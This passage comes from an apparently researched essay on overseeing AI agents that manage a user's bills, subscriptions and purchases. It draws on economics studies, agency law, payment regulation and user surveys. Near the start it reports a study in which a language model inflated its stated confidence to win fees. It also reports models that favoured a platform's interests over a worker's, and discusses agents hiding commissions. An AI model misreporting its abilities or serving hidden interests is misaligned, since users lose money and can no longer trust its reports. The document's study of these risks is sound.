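An agent can also mislead its user before the work begins, by exaggerating how likely it is to succeed. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse this with a mathematical model. A user has a task whose success is worth *r* to her. If she does it herself, it costs her effort *e* and always succeeds. If she delegates, she pays a fee *c*, which is less than *e*, but the agent may fail. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success. Delegating is better for her when

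*p* × *r* − *c* > *r* − *e*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*

Suppose success is worth $100 to a user, she would pay $40 to avoid the effort of doing the task herself, and the agent's fee is $10. She should delegate only if the agent has a better than 70% chance of succeeding.

The agent knows whether its chance of succeeding at each task is high or low, and reports one or the other to the user. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents are honest, while others are strategic and report whatever will earn them the most in fees over time. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or how able it is, and she finds out whether a task succeeded only if she delegated it.

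Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing what it does. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when an agent said it was confident and then failed, since even a 90% chance fails one time in ten. A strategic agent would therefore start making false claims of confidence, because they would win the fee without damaging its reputation. An agent can also gain by pretending to be less able than it is, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are in the minority.

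They then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In a second test, the model had to estimate its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it was right 72.6% of the time and reported an average confidence of 82.2%, so it was overconfident by about ten percentage points. The game's incentives widened that gap to about nineteen points. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time when asked directly and 74% of the time in the game.

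Arghal and colleagues combined the measured behaviour with their model to calculate how much this would harm a user. A trusting user, who takes every report at face value, loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A sophisticated user, who knows exactly how the agent distorts its reports and responds as well as anyone could, still can't recover 71% of that loss.

To see why, suppose, using the figures above, that the user has ten tasks. The agent has a 90% chance of success on five easy ones and a 40% chance on five hard ones. Any task she does herself leaves her with $60. Delegating an easy task leaves her with $80 on average, which is $20 better than doing it herself. Delegating a hard one leaves her with an average of $30, so she loses $30 by not doing it herself.

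- An honest agent tells her which tasks are which. She delegates the five easy ones and gains $100.
- A strategic agent says it is confident about all ten. A trusting user delegates everything, gains $100 on the easy tasks and loses $150 on the hard ones. She ends up $50 worse off than with no agent.
- A sceptical user ignores the claims and does everything herself. She avoids losing the $50, but she also misses the $100, because nobody has told her which five tasks to hand over.

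A sceptical user can avoid acting on a worthless report but still doesn't have a useful one. The trusting user in this example would have benefited overall if more than six of the ten tasks had been easy. Arghal and colleagues calculate a similar threshold. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is worse off than with no agent when fewer than 64% of agents are able. Her loss is more than five times the potential gain if no agents are able, and still 36% of that gain if all are. Too much suspicion can also hurt a user. When more than 73% of agents are able, the trusting user does better than a sophisticated one who starts with too low an opinion of them.

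These figures depend on the payoffs in the model and on how one language model behaved when its instructions rewarded it for collecting fees. The user in the model is a formula that updates its beliefs perfectly, which few people do. The model also assumes that the user learns the outcome of every task she delegates, but with background work she may not. If Ana's agent says it is confident of recovering a refund and fails, she may never hear that it failed. In the model, the risk of losing the user's trust after a failure is the main restraint on a strategic agent, and a failure nobody sees carries no such risk. Independent testers could supply some of the missing information by checking outcomes that individual users don't.

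### What a bank statement leaves out

If Ana does look at her bank statement and finds a payment, she knows what her agent bought, but she may not be able to tell from the statement whether the purchase was good for her. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for governments that set income tax.

Economists usually assume that people choose how much to work. If someone works 40 hours when she could have worked 38 or 42, the pay for the last hour presumably just about makes up for the effort, so a small change in her hours would hardly affect her well-being. This reasoning fails if an AI agent chooses her shifts by a rule that the government can't see.

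Imagine two drivers who each earn $900 a week. After a tax rise, each earns $20 less. The first driver's agent had been giving her too many shifts because the platform profits from completed trips, so working a little less is good for her. The second driver's agent had been too cautious about tiring her out, so the same change is bad for her. The tax office sees identical earnings and an identical response. Zhang and colleagues call such income welfare-opaque, and they prove that the usual tax statistics can match exactly while the effects on welfare differ. What the government would need to know is the following gap:

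gap = value to the worker of the take-home pay from one more dollar earned − cost to her of the extra work

The gap is zero if the agent chose what she would have chosen for herself, negative if she is working too much, and positive if she is working too little.

An agent can go wrong by misunderstanding what its user wants or by giving weight to someone else's interests. Zhang and colleagues tested the second by asking five AI models to choose a worker's weekly hours from 27 options, each scored for how good it was for the worker. When the instructions mentioned only the worker, the models picked the best-scoring option every time. When the researchers added a platform's interest in getting more work done, Claude still mostly picked that option, GPT-mini mostly raised the hours, GLM mostly lowered them, and Qwen did both. So even someone who knows that an agent has a conflict of interest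 can't assume she knows how it will change the agent's choices.

The paper concerns income, but its reasoning applies fairly well to purchases. A $60 grocery order looks the same on a statement whether the agent chose the food Ana likes best or used the shop that pays its developer a commission. Ana knows her own tastes, which the tax office doesn't, so she can tell that she doesn't like the coffee. But she still can't see the offers the agent passed over, and those were what mattered with the bicycle.

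Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent can leave someone much better off than she would have been alone and still choose less well than it could have. Suppose the shop in Refund had owed Ana $300. The $240 the agent recovered would be $240 more than she would have claimed herself, but $60 less than a better agent would have recovered. If she saw the payment on her statement, she would probably be pleased, and she would have no reason to suspect that $60 was missing.

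### Electricity bills that nobody reads

People automated payments long before AI agents could make them, and economists have measured some of the results. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, studied customers who let an electricity company take payment directly from their accounts, so they no longer had to look at a bill. According to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015), his data came from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned company in South Carolina, and covered 1994 to 2010, with more than 14 million monthly records for homes and 3 million for businesses. Sexton compared customers' electricity use before and after they enrolled, with customers who hadn't enrolled as a comparison group.

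Enrolment raised household use by 4.0% and business use by as much as 8.1%. Low-income customers who joined a scheme that spread their costs evenly over the year used 6.7% more. Sexton attributes this to people behaving as if a price were lower once they stop seeing it. Customers chose whether to enrol, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time, but the comparison with other customers makes that less likely to explain the whole effect.

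If Ana's $120 bill is for a month's electricity, an extra 4% would come to $4.80 a month, or about $58 a year. That is more than the $35 late fee her agent saved her in Bill. Unlike the late fee, though, the $58 buys her a slightly warmer flat and perhaps more use of the dryer. A hedonist would count as harm only the extra comfort she would have had by spending the money on something else. A desire theorist might ask whether she would still want the warmer flat if she saw the price.

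Unlike a direct debit, Ana's agent could read every bill, notice that her use had risen and move her to a cheaper tariff. But the extra electricity use in Sexton's study came from what people did at home once they stopped seeing their bills. An agent that checks and pays the bills without mentioning them removes the same reminder, so the effect could well be just as large. Sexton suggested making customers click once a month to approve the payment, which would take a few seconds and show them the price.

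### Subscriptions that outlast their use

In Subscription, the agent renews a service Ana no longer wants. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment card replacements to estimate how often people pay for such services when no agent is involved. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber usually has to give the company the new card's details, so the subscription ends if they do nothing. If people were happy with what they were paying for, a new card should make little difference to how many stay subscribed.

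The researchers used records from a large American card network for ten popular services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security. They followed people whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by 8 points a month around the time a card was replaced. Grocery spending recovered completely after the replacement, so people hadn't moved their spending to another card.

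This could happen because people don't think about their subscriptions, or because they want to cancel but put off the bother. The data fit both explanations. If inattention is the whole cause, the average subscriber makes a real decision about a service in only 18% of ordinary months, ranging from about 4% to 50% across the ten services. Sellers then earn 87% more from a given group of subscribers than they would if everyone were attentive. If the bother of cancelling is the whole cause, the figure is 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably more important, but they call the evidence circumstantial.

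At the average rate, Ana would take about five and a half months to reconsider her $15 service, which would cost her roughly $83. She would have about a one in eleven chance of going a whole year without reconsidering it and losing $180. For the service with the least attentive subscribers, that chance would be more than half. These estimates are rough because they treat every user as average and every month as independent, but they suggest that Ana's case is fairly ordinary.

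An agent could make such losses rarer or more common. Einav and colleagues mention that companies already sell services that find and cancel unwanted subscriptions. A background agent could do this every month. But an agent trying to be helpful might also enter the new card's details whenever the bank replaces a card, which would remove the interruption that made many people in the study stop paying. Nothing in Ana's accounts would look wrong, because every payment would go through on time.

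To cancel the right services, the agent also has to know which ones she values. If she hasn't opened a film service for six months, that is good evidence that she doesn't want it. If she hasn't opened a home security service for that long, it may mean that the service is doing what she pays for. Some cancellations in the study were also temporary. Of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, about a fifth later returned.

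### Credit cards paid on time and paid too little

Automatic credit-card payments are the closest older parallel to Bill, because they protect people from forgetting. But they can do this while leaving a more expensive problem unaddressed. A cardholder can usually choose to pay the full balance, a fixed amount or the lender's required minimum. In Britain the minimum is typically that month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance, so someone who pays only the minimum stays in debt for years.

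*Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) used British card records from 2013 and 2014 to match 3,311 cards whose holders switched to automatic minimum payments with similar cards whose holders didn't. After the switch, missed payments fell from about 12% of months to 1%. But partial payments above the minimum, which people used to make by hand, also fell, from about 40% of months to 10%. Overall, the switch reduced what people paid by about 40%, or £148 a month.

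People paid considerably more in extra interest than they avoided in late fees. The researchers estimate that cardholders who used automatic minimum payments could have saved 19.8% of their interest and fees by not switching to them. That is about 8% of all the interest and fees in the British market. Cardholders who switch get fewer unpleasant letters and may feel that their money is in better order, even though their debt lasts longer.

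American evidence gives more weight to the benefits. Wang (2024), in *To Pay or Autopay?*, studied about 63,000 accounts at a company whose customers tended to have low credit scores or short credit histories. The company twice changed how many new customers had to link their bank accounts, which suddenly made it easier or harder to enrol in automatic payment. Customers who joined just before and just after each change were otherwise much alike, so Wang could compare them to estimate the effect of enrolment. Enrolment raised the likelihood of making the minimum payment by 20 to 29 percentage points. In one of the two comparisons, it also made the lender 13 to 19 points less likely to write off the debt, but the other showed no clear effect on write-offs. A write-off seriously damages a person's credit record, so avoiding one could affect whether they can rent a flat or borrow for a car, though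 they may never know they avoided it.

A large experiment in Britain gives reason to doubt that cardholders would pay off their debts if only they looked at them. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) tested a change to the enrolment page on 40,708 people who had just opened a card. For half of them, the page no longer showed the option to pay the minimum automatically. Enrolment in that option dropped from 36.9% to 9.6%, and fewer people paid exactly the minimum, but after six months their debts were not significantly lower.

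People chose fixed payments only slightly above the minimum, made fewer extra payments by hand, or didn't enrol at all and missed more payments. The researchers think the best explanation is that many of them had no spare money. Among the people whose bank records the researchers could see, half had almost nothing in their accounts at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card.

The experiment doesn't refute the earlier study, because the two tested different things. Sakaguchi and colleagues studied existing cardholders who changed how they paid, while the later experiment removed an option once and didn't make anyone look at their debt each month. But cardholders may switch to the minimum because they expect to be short of money, which would exaggerate the effect of not looking. Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the number of a person's neighbours who had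 switched, and still found a large drop in payments. Inattention probably explains part of the low repayments, and lack of cash explains a good deal of the rest.

People learn from some losses. In *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (2019), Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues found that late fees fall sharply over the first few months after people get a card. The whole decline came from people who set up automatic payments after paying late. Those who kept paying manually remained just as likely to incur a fee, even though they had enough money available. A late fee is a separate charge with an obvious cause, so it prompts some people to change their behavior. Extra interest builds up gradually, and nobody is told that they could have made a larger payment.

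### What changes when the agent can check

A direct debit repeats one instruction, but an agent can look at all of a person's finances, so it could avoid some of the losses in these studies. Suppose Ana owes $1,000 on a card at 20% interest and has $3,000 in an account she rarely opens. An automatic minimum payment would leave both sums where they are. An agent could notice them and suggest paying off the card, which would save her about $200 over a year if she would otherwise have owed the full amount throughout. It could do much less for a cardholder with no savings, though it might time payments to avoid fees.

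The agent is most useful when it has a clear standard to check against. It can spot a duplicate charge, a late fee or a tariff that costs more than another for the same electricity. It is less reliable when the answer depends on what Ana values, such as whether she still wants a subscription or would rather keep her savings than clear her debt. In those cases it may have to ask her, because an agent told only to deal with the bills might otherwise pay the minimum every month.

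Ana also can't rely on the agent to check its own deals. If it accepted $38 for her bicycle because it bargains badly, it may judge $38 to be a good price for the same reason. If its developer earns a commission, the agent might leave that out when it explains why it chose a shop. A second agent from another company could get quotes for a sample of the same purchases, much as Anthropic's parallel markets priced the same goods twice. If the second agent had no stake in the result, its quotes would at least give Ana the comparison she lost when she stopped shopping for herself.

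## What does the law require of those who act for others unseen?

People relied on human agents they couldn't watch long before AI agents existed, and American courts have worked out what human agents owe the people they act for. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) sets out the rules. It isn't binding in itself, but courts often follow it.

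### What a human assistant would owe Ana

If a human assistant did everything that Ana's background agent does, section 8.11 of the Restatement would require him to make a reasonable effort to tell her any facts he knew or should have known that were material to his duties or that he had reason to think she would want. He could withhold such facts only if he owed someone else a stronger duty to keep them confidential. Under section 8.12, he would also have to keep her money separate from his own, record what he received and paid out for her, and show her those records.

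If the shop in Refund had underpaid Ana by $60 and the assistant knew, he would have to tell her, since almost anyone would want to know. But Ana could release him from much of his duty to inform her and account to her. What he must tell her depends on what she has indicated she wants to hear, and they can change his duty to account by agreement. If she asked him to pay her bills for a year without reporting to her, he would do nothing wrong by complying.

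A principal has less freedom to waive her agent's loyalty. He may not take a commission from a third party for work he does for her unless she consents. Under section 8.06, he must first disclose every material fact, except facts that she has indicated she already knows or "does not wish to know". Her consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that she could reasonably expect. Ana could therefore let her assistant take commissions from grocery shops and ask not to hear the amounts, but telling him to do whatever he likes would not be enough.

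These rules might exist because information makes principals better off, or because principals are entitled to check and direct what others do in their name. Section 8.01 of the Restatement gives some support to the first explanation, since it requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. But the principal largely decides what counts as her benefit. An agent must follow her lawful instructions, and his authority depends on what he reasonably believes she wishes, given what she has told him. If Ana insists on paying for a gym she never visits, her assistant can advise against it, but he can't cancel the membership for her own good.

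The assistant's authority ends when he should reasonably conclude that Ana would no longer agree to what he is doing. In Subscription, if he had heard her complain that she never used the $15 service, he would have to ask her before renewing it. This rule resembles the view that a past desire stops counting once the person has lost it, but under the law, the agent's authority depends on what he had reason to believe, not on what the principal secretly wanted.

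Courts also enforce loyalty when disloyalty has caused the principal no loss. In *Tarnowski v. Resop* (1952), a buyer's agent secretly took a commission from the sellers of a business. The buyer had already recovered his money from the sellers, but the Minnesota Supreme Court still let him claim the commission from the agent, and held that he could have done so even if the deal had been profitable for him. The same reasoning would cover an assistant who favoured shops that paid him, even if their prices were no higher.

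A defender of the welfare explanation can reply that the rule protects principals in general. A principal who can't watch her agent will seldom be able to prove what she lost through a secret commission, so the law removes the agent's temptation to take one. That is probably part of the reason for the rule, but the buyer in *Tarnowski* did not have to show that he was worse off, financially or otherwise.

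### Knowing something because an agent knows it

Under section 5.03, the law treats a principal as having notice of facts that her agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. Suppose Ana's electricity company writes that her cheap tariff will end on 1 June unless she renews it, and her assistant opens the letter but forgets to mention it. Ana can't then tell the company she had no notice. The rule has exceptions for an agent who acts against the principal and for one who owes someone else a duty of secrecy.

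The rule applies only to the principal's dealings with third parties. The assistant could not defend himself against Ana by arguing that his knowledge of the tariff counted as hers. Ana chose the assistant, so the company should not suffer because he failed to pass on a letter. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains much of the field with the idea that a principal who chooses to act through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences along with the gains.

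The law attributes knowledge to Ana to decide who bears a loss. Such knowledge is very different from the awareness that Forrester requires for a benefit.

### Contracts that nobody reads

Ana's background agent owes her none of the assistant's duties, because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it that cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The company that runs the program might owe her those duties if it had agreed to act on her behalf and under her control, but it is unclear when a consumer's agreement with a developer would amount to that. In Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard presents policymakers with a choice between requiring AI agents to primarily represent their users and letting them serve the companies that deploy them.

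Although the program owes Ana nothing, it can commit her to a contract. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting or responding to a transaction without review by an individual. Under section 14, which Minnesota enacted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

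The official comment on section 14 explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. So Ana can't escape a purchase merely by showing that she never saw it. But section 14 doesn't make every such purchase valid. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and someone may dispute whether the agent was acting for her.

The act gives more relief for certain human mistakes. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error she makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must act promptly once she learns of the error and not have benefited from what she received. The rule may protect Ana if she types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page, but not if her own agent orders ten by mistake. In that case she has to rely on the general law of mistake or on the shop's returns policy.

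### What Ana loses by not reading a bank statement

Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, determines what consumers can lose by leaving bank statements unread. Suppose a thief obtains the number of the account that Ana rarely opens and takes $200 from it on 15 February and on the 15th of every month after that. On 1 March, the bank sends her a statement showing the first withdrawal. She loses nothing if she reports it within 60 days, by 30 April.

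Instead, she notices on 2 January, by which time the thief has taken $2,200. She is not liable for the $600 taken in February, March and April. But she may have to bear all $1,600 of the eight withdrawals made after the deadline if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented them. The $600 can also be harder to get back. Consumer Compliance Outlook (2021), a Federal Reserve publication, explains that a bank no longer has to follow the usual procedure for resolving errors if it hears of an unauthorised transfer more than 60 days after sending the statement. That procedure includes a deadline for investigating and, in many cases, a provisional credit.

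A different time limit applies when a consumer loses a card or another means of access to the account. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, she can be liable for up to $50 if she notifies the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and up to $500 if she doesn't. The 60-day period instead begins when the bank sends the statement, whether or not she opens it.

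The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau states in its official interpretation that receiving a statement can be one factor in deciding whether the consumer knew of the loss. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that banks must extend the time limits when circumstances such as hospitalisation or extended travel delayed the consumer's report. Leaving one's accounts to an AI agent is not among the examples, and it would be hard to argue that it is comparable to hospitalisation.

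The 60-day rule gives Watch a practical value even if Ana never notices it. If her agent spots the first withdrawal and she reports it by 30 April, the monitoring could save her $1,600. The agent might even report it for her, because the official interpretation accepts notice from a person acting on the consumer's behalf. But a bank may ask for proof that whoever contacts it represents the customer, so it might refuse a message from a program. Merely recording the theft in a log would not help meet the deadline.

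### When the agent itself makes the payment

Regulation E protects Ana much less against her own agent. The eCFR defines a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition also excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given an access device, until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. An access device can be a card, a code or any other means of getting into the account, according to the CFPB.

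If Ana gives the company behind her agent a way to pay from her account, and the agent then spends $15 renewing a service she doesn't want, the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised. She can still complain to the service or the developer, but she can't expect the bank to return the money as it would after a theft. To stop later payments, she would need to withdraw the agent's access and notify the bank, which she is unlikely to do if she doesn't know about the payments.

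The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* advise that a consumer whom a fraudster has tricked into sharing her account details has not "furnished" an access device, so transfers made with those details can still be unauthorised. That protects Ana if a criminal poses as a personal agent and asks for her password. It doesn't clearly protect her if she gives access to a genuine agent and a malicious website then tricks the agent into paying, because nobody deceived Ana herself.

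The words "no benefit" make the rule depend partly on something like welfare. Suppose a neighbour used Ana's card without permission to pay her overdue $120 electricity bill. She might be furious, but the payment cleared her debt, so the bank could argue that she benefited and that the transfer was not unauthorised. Under the regulation, it doesn't matter whether she knew about the payment or felt better for it. Benefit here seems to mean roughly receiving something of value, which would include many things that a hedonist or a desire theorist would not count as benefits.

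### Trusts whose beneficiaries don't know

Under trust law, a person can even be a beneficiary for years before she hears of it. In a trust, one person gives property to a trustee to manage for someone else. Most American states have adopted some form of a model law called the Uniform Trust Code. By default, its Section 813 requires trustees to keep the main beneficiaries reasonably informed of what they need to know to protect their interests. When a trust becomes irrevocable, the trustee must tell them within 60 days that it exists. The trustee must also send a report at least once a year to those entitled to distributions, though a beneficiary can waive the reports.

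Section 813 gives protecting beneficiaries as the reason for reporting, and section 1005 of the same code ties the deadline for suing to what the report discloses. A beneficiary who has received a report that adequately discloses a possible breach of trust and explains the time limit has only one year to sue. Without such a report, she has much longer. Trustees therefore have their own reason to send full reports. Unlike a bank statement under Regulation E, a trustee's report has to disclose the problem before the short deadline starts to run.

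Section 3303 of title 12 of the Delaware Code lets settlors write trust terms that restrict or remove, for a period, a beneficiary's right to be informed of her interest. The period can depend on her age, the settlor's lifetime, a fixed number of years or an event that is certain to happen. Lawyers call such arrangements silent trusts. The uniform code's rule that beneficiaries aged 25 or over must always be told of the trust is optional, so states that adopt the code can also allow silent trusts.

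Suppose an aunt leaves $200,000 in a silent trust for Ana until she turns 35. Ana is 24 and does not know about it. Legally, she already has an interest in the money, and the trustee would wrong her by stealing it. A hedonist would say that the trust has not yet benefited her, unless the trustee has spent some of the money on her in a way that improved her life. On the unrestricted desire theory, the trust might already benefit her if she wants financial security for its own sake.

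The aunt's reason for secrecy is usually Ana's welfare. She may fear that a rich 24-year-old would drop out of her training, and someone who values achievement could agree that Ana is better off not knowing. But ignorance can also harm Ana, who at 28 might turn down a job she would love because she believes she can't afford the lower pay. The law lets the aunt take this risk on Ana's behalf.

Someone may still need to check the trustee while the beneficiary doesn't know about the trust. Delaware lets the trust appoint a designated representative to receive information and act for her during that time. The representative can catch a dishonest trustee, so Ana's money can be safe even though she has no idea it exists. But she can't plan her life around the trust unless she is told about it, so a report to her would serve a purpose that the representative can't.

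### Blind trusts for officials

A blind trust also keeps its beneficiary ignorant, but it does so to protect the public. An American official who owned shares in a drug company might favour it when making decisions about medicines. Under the Ethics in Government Act, the official can hand the shares to an independent trustee, who may sell them and buy others without telling the official what the trust now holds. The official may be told the trust's total value, or its total income or loss, each quarter, and may also receive the summary figures needed for a tax return.

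The one exception is that the trustee must tell the official when the trust has sold all of an original holding, or when that holding's value has fallen below $1,000. Until then, the law still treats the official as having a financial interest in the company whose shares were held, because someone who put shares in a drug company into a trust last month has good reason to think they are still there.

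The arrangement makes sense only if people can benefit from investments they can't identify. If a hidden holding doubles in value, the official becomes richer and may later spend the money, but doesn't know enough to act to increase that gain. The official does see a quarterly total, which would reveal a disastrous trustee. In the terms used for Ana's agent, the official gets a summary without the detail behind it.

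Blind trusts are a useful precedent for people who want to delegate a task and forget about it, because they replace the owner's supervision with other safeguards. The trustee must be independent, and an ethics office must approve the arrangement. If Ana's agent chooses between shops while its developer earns commission from one of them, she is as uninformed as the owner of a blind trust but lacks the protection of an independent trustee.

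### What regulators ask of AI agents

British regulators have begun to apply these concerns to AI agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) warns that long delegation may weaken people's ability to notice errors or choices that don't suit them. Its main example is an agent much like Ana's, which looks for better deals, flags unused subscriptions and switches providers. The CMA suggests that such an agent should alert the user before high-impact or irreversible decisions and obtain confirmation for high-risk ones. It also suggests strong audit logs, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. These safeguards are illustrative and create no new legal duties.

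Consumer law already applies to AI agents, however. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. Businesses that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A company that uses an agent to find customers the cheapest deal should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. That information would be useful to someone like the bicycle's owner in Project Deal.

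On 24 November 2026, the day Meta launched Muse in Britain, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers after discussions with the authority. The CMA expects suppliers to give users the right information at the right time and to let them easily control what an agent can access and how independently it can act. It also urges users to check their settings regularly. A user who does so can keep her agent's permissions as she wants them and still not know that it has been paying too much for groceries.

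The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial services, set out its expectations for firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It wants agents to have clear limits, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). Consumers may not realise how little protection they have without such rules. The FCA's *The Mills Review* found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but have limited awareness that the formal routes to redress won't apply.

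### Recording what an absent user authorised

Older payment rules assume that a person approves each payment, or at least a series of similar ones. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month. She hasn't authorised any specific purchase, so it is unclear which purchases are unauthorised and who should pay for a bad one. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the Mills Review recommends that consumers should be able to give agents authority that has defined limits, that they can revoke and that others can verify.

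Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a technical attempt to provide such evidence. Its first version relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without detection. If the user is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and the price. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate beforehand. This describes in ordinary language what the agent may buy, has an expiry date, and can restrict the agent to certain shops or to returnable goods. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

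Suppose Ana signs an intent mandate, valid until the end of November, for a winter coat costing no more than $150 from either of two shops. She goes on holiday, and the agent buys one for $140. If she later denied agreeing to the purchase, the record would give the shop evidence that she had. If the agent had instead bought a $210 coat, or bought one in December, the record would help her show that it had exceeded its authority. Under the first version of the protocol, a shop that is unsure what she wants can require her to confirm.

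The mandate can't prove that the $140 coat was a good choice. The signature would be just as valid if the other shop had the same coat for $95, or if Ana had meant a coat for her brother but forgotten to mention his size. A vague mandate gives her little protection, because almost anything the agent buys will fall within it.

If companies used mandates for renewals, the expiry date could limit Ana's loss in Subscription. She could authorise the $15-a-month service for three months at a time, and the agent would need a new signature to continue. She could then lose at most $45 before having to decide again, compared with $180 over the year. But she would have to answer four requests a year for each subscription she wanted to keep on those terms.

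## What do users want reported, and what do they do with reports?

Four renewal requests a year will save Ana money on the $15 service only if she reads one and decides she no longer wants it. If she taps "yes" each time without looking, she still loses $180 and has four more messages to deal with.

Reports can fail in similar ways. Ana may never read the agent's report. She may read it and miss the mistake, or see the mistake and do nothing about it. Good news may please her or stop her worrying even if she does nothing, but she can recover money only if someone acts on the report. Developers can easily count the reports an agent sends, but they need research to find out whether users read them and what they do next.

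### Which tasks would people hand over?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one randomly selected task from each area and rated, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

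Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health was lowest at 1.51. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of their answers and none of it in 16%. They were divided on personal finance, which includes managing subscriptions, wanting AI to do everything in 17% of those answers and nothing in 19%.

The high score for communication is weak evidence that people would be glad of the message in Birthday. The five communication tasks were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, arranging appointments and dealing with customer service. Some are closer to Refund than to writing to a brother, and someone who asks for a draft can still read it before sending it.

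The researchers also asked how worried people would be that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. People who worried more wanted to delegate slightly less. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with 0.077 points less delegation, so the most worried people would want to delegate only about 0.3 points less than the least worried, other things being equal. An extra point of trust in the agent was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. The link with worry may be weak partly because the list included chores such as tracking lost luggage, which few people find fulfilling.

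People also rated how much the results of each task affected their long-term well-being or identity. After the researchers accounted for the area of life and people's other answers, these ratings did not predict how much people would delegate. The survey therefore found no evidence that people hold back the tasks that matter most to their well-being.

### Keeping the last word

People who wanted AI to do at least a little of a task then described in their own words how it should do it. One person wanted the AI to find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." Another wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and show proof of the cancellation. The researchers conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say.

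The counts support this conclusion less than the quotations do. In the 2,156 usable answers, people explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did only 8.8% of the time, and asked for sources, reasons or proof only 3.3% of the time. They asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48% of the answers.

These figures probably understate how many people want to hear back, because nobody asked participants about approval or proof. People who ask a plumber to fix a tap seldom add that they want to know if he can't. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most participants knew AI well, so they may have been more relaxed about AI than other users.

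The wish for control was much clearer in interviews. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in Britain to develop agents to represent them in decisions about home energy. At first, all of them preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence once they had come to trust it. One woman said she couldn't understand energy tariffs and would happily let AI find the best one, so people can want to make the final decision even on subjects they would rather not think about.

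Each participant corrected the written description of them that their agent used, and most came to feel that the agent represented them well. Fell then asked the participants and their agents the same questions about energy separately, and their answers matched only some of the time. He suggests that taking part can make people trust an agent too much. With only 12 participants this is tentative, but it is a reason not to treat a user's feeling that her agent consulted her as evidence that it understood her.

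### What OpenClaw's users write about it

People who already use an agent know more about what they find lacking. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from the first months of 2026 and kept 73,093 first-person accounts. The language model GPT-5 mini labelled each account with what mattered most to the writer, such as affordability or control, and whether the writer had got it.

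Users got what mattered to them in 67.7% of posts about how effectively the agent did its tasks, but in only 34.7% of posts about the resources it used and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. Of the 18 aspects of the agent that the researchers distinguished, users were least satisfied with how it accounted for its use of resources. Users who described what the agent had delivered were usually satisfied, while those who described supervising it were mostly dissatisfied. This complicates the case for sending users more reports, because checking reports is a form of supervision.

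The 10.7% doesn't measure how often users stayed safe, because people who write about risk are usually reporting a problem, while those whose files stayed private have little reason to post. The writers chose to discuss OpenClaw in public, and they could write only about what they had noticed. Someone whose agent overpaid for groceries all spring without their noticing might well have praised it.

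The labels are uncertain too. Ma and colleagues tested them on 400 posts that they had also used to refine their categories, and the people checking could see the model's labels before choosing their own. That test can't establish how often the model mislabelled the other posts. The broad contrast between results and supervision is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

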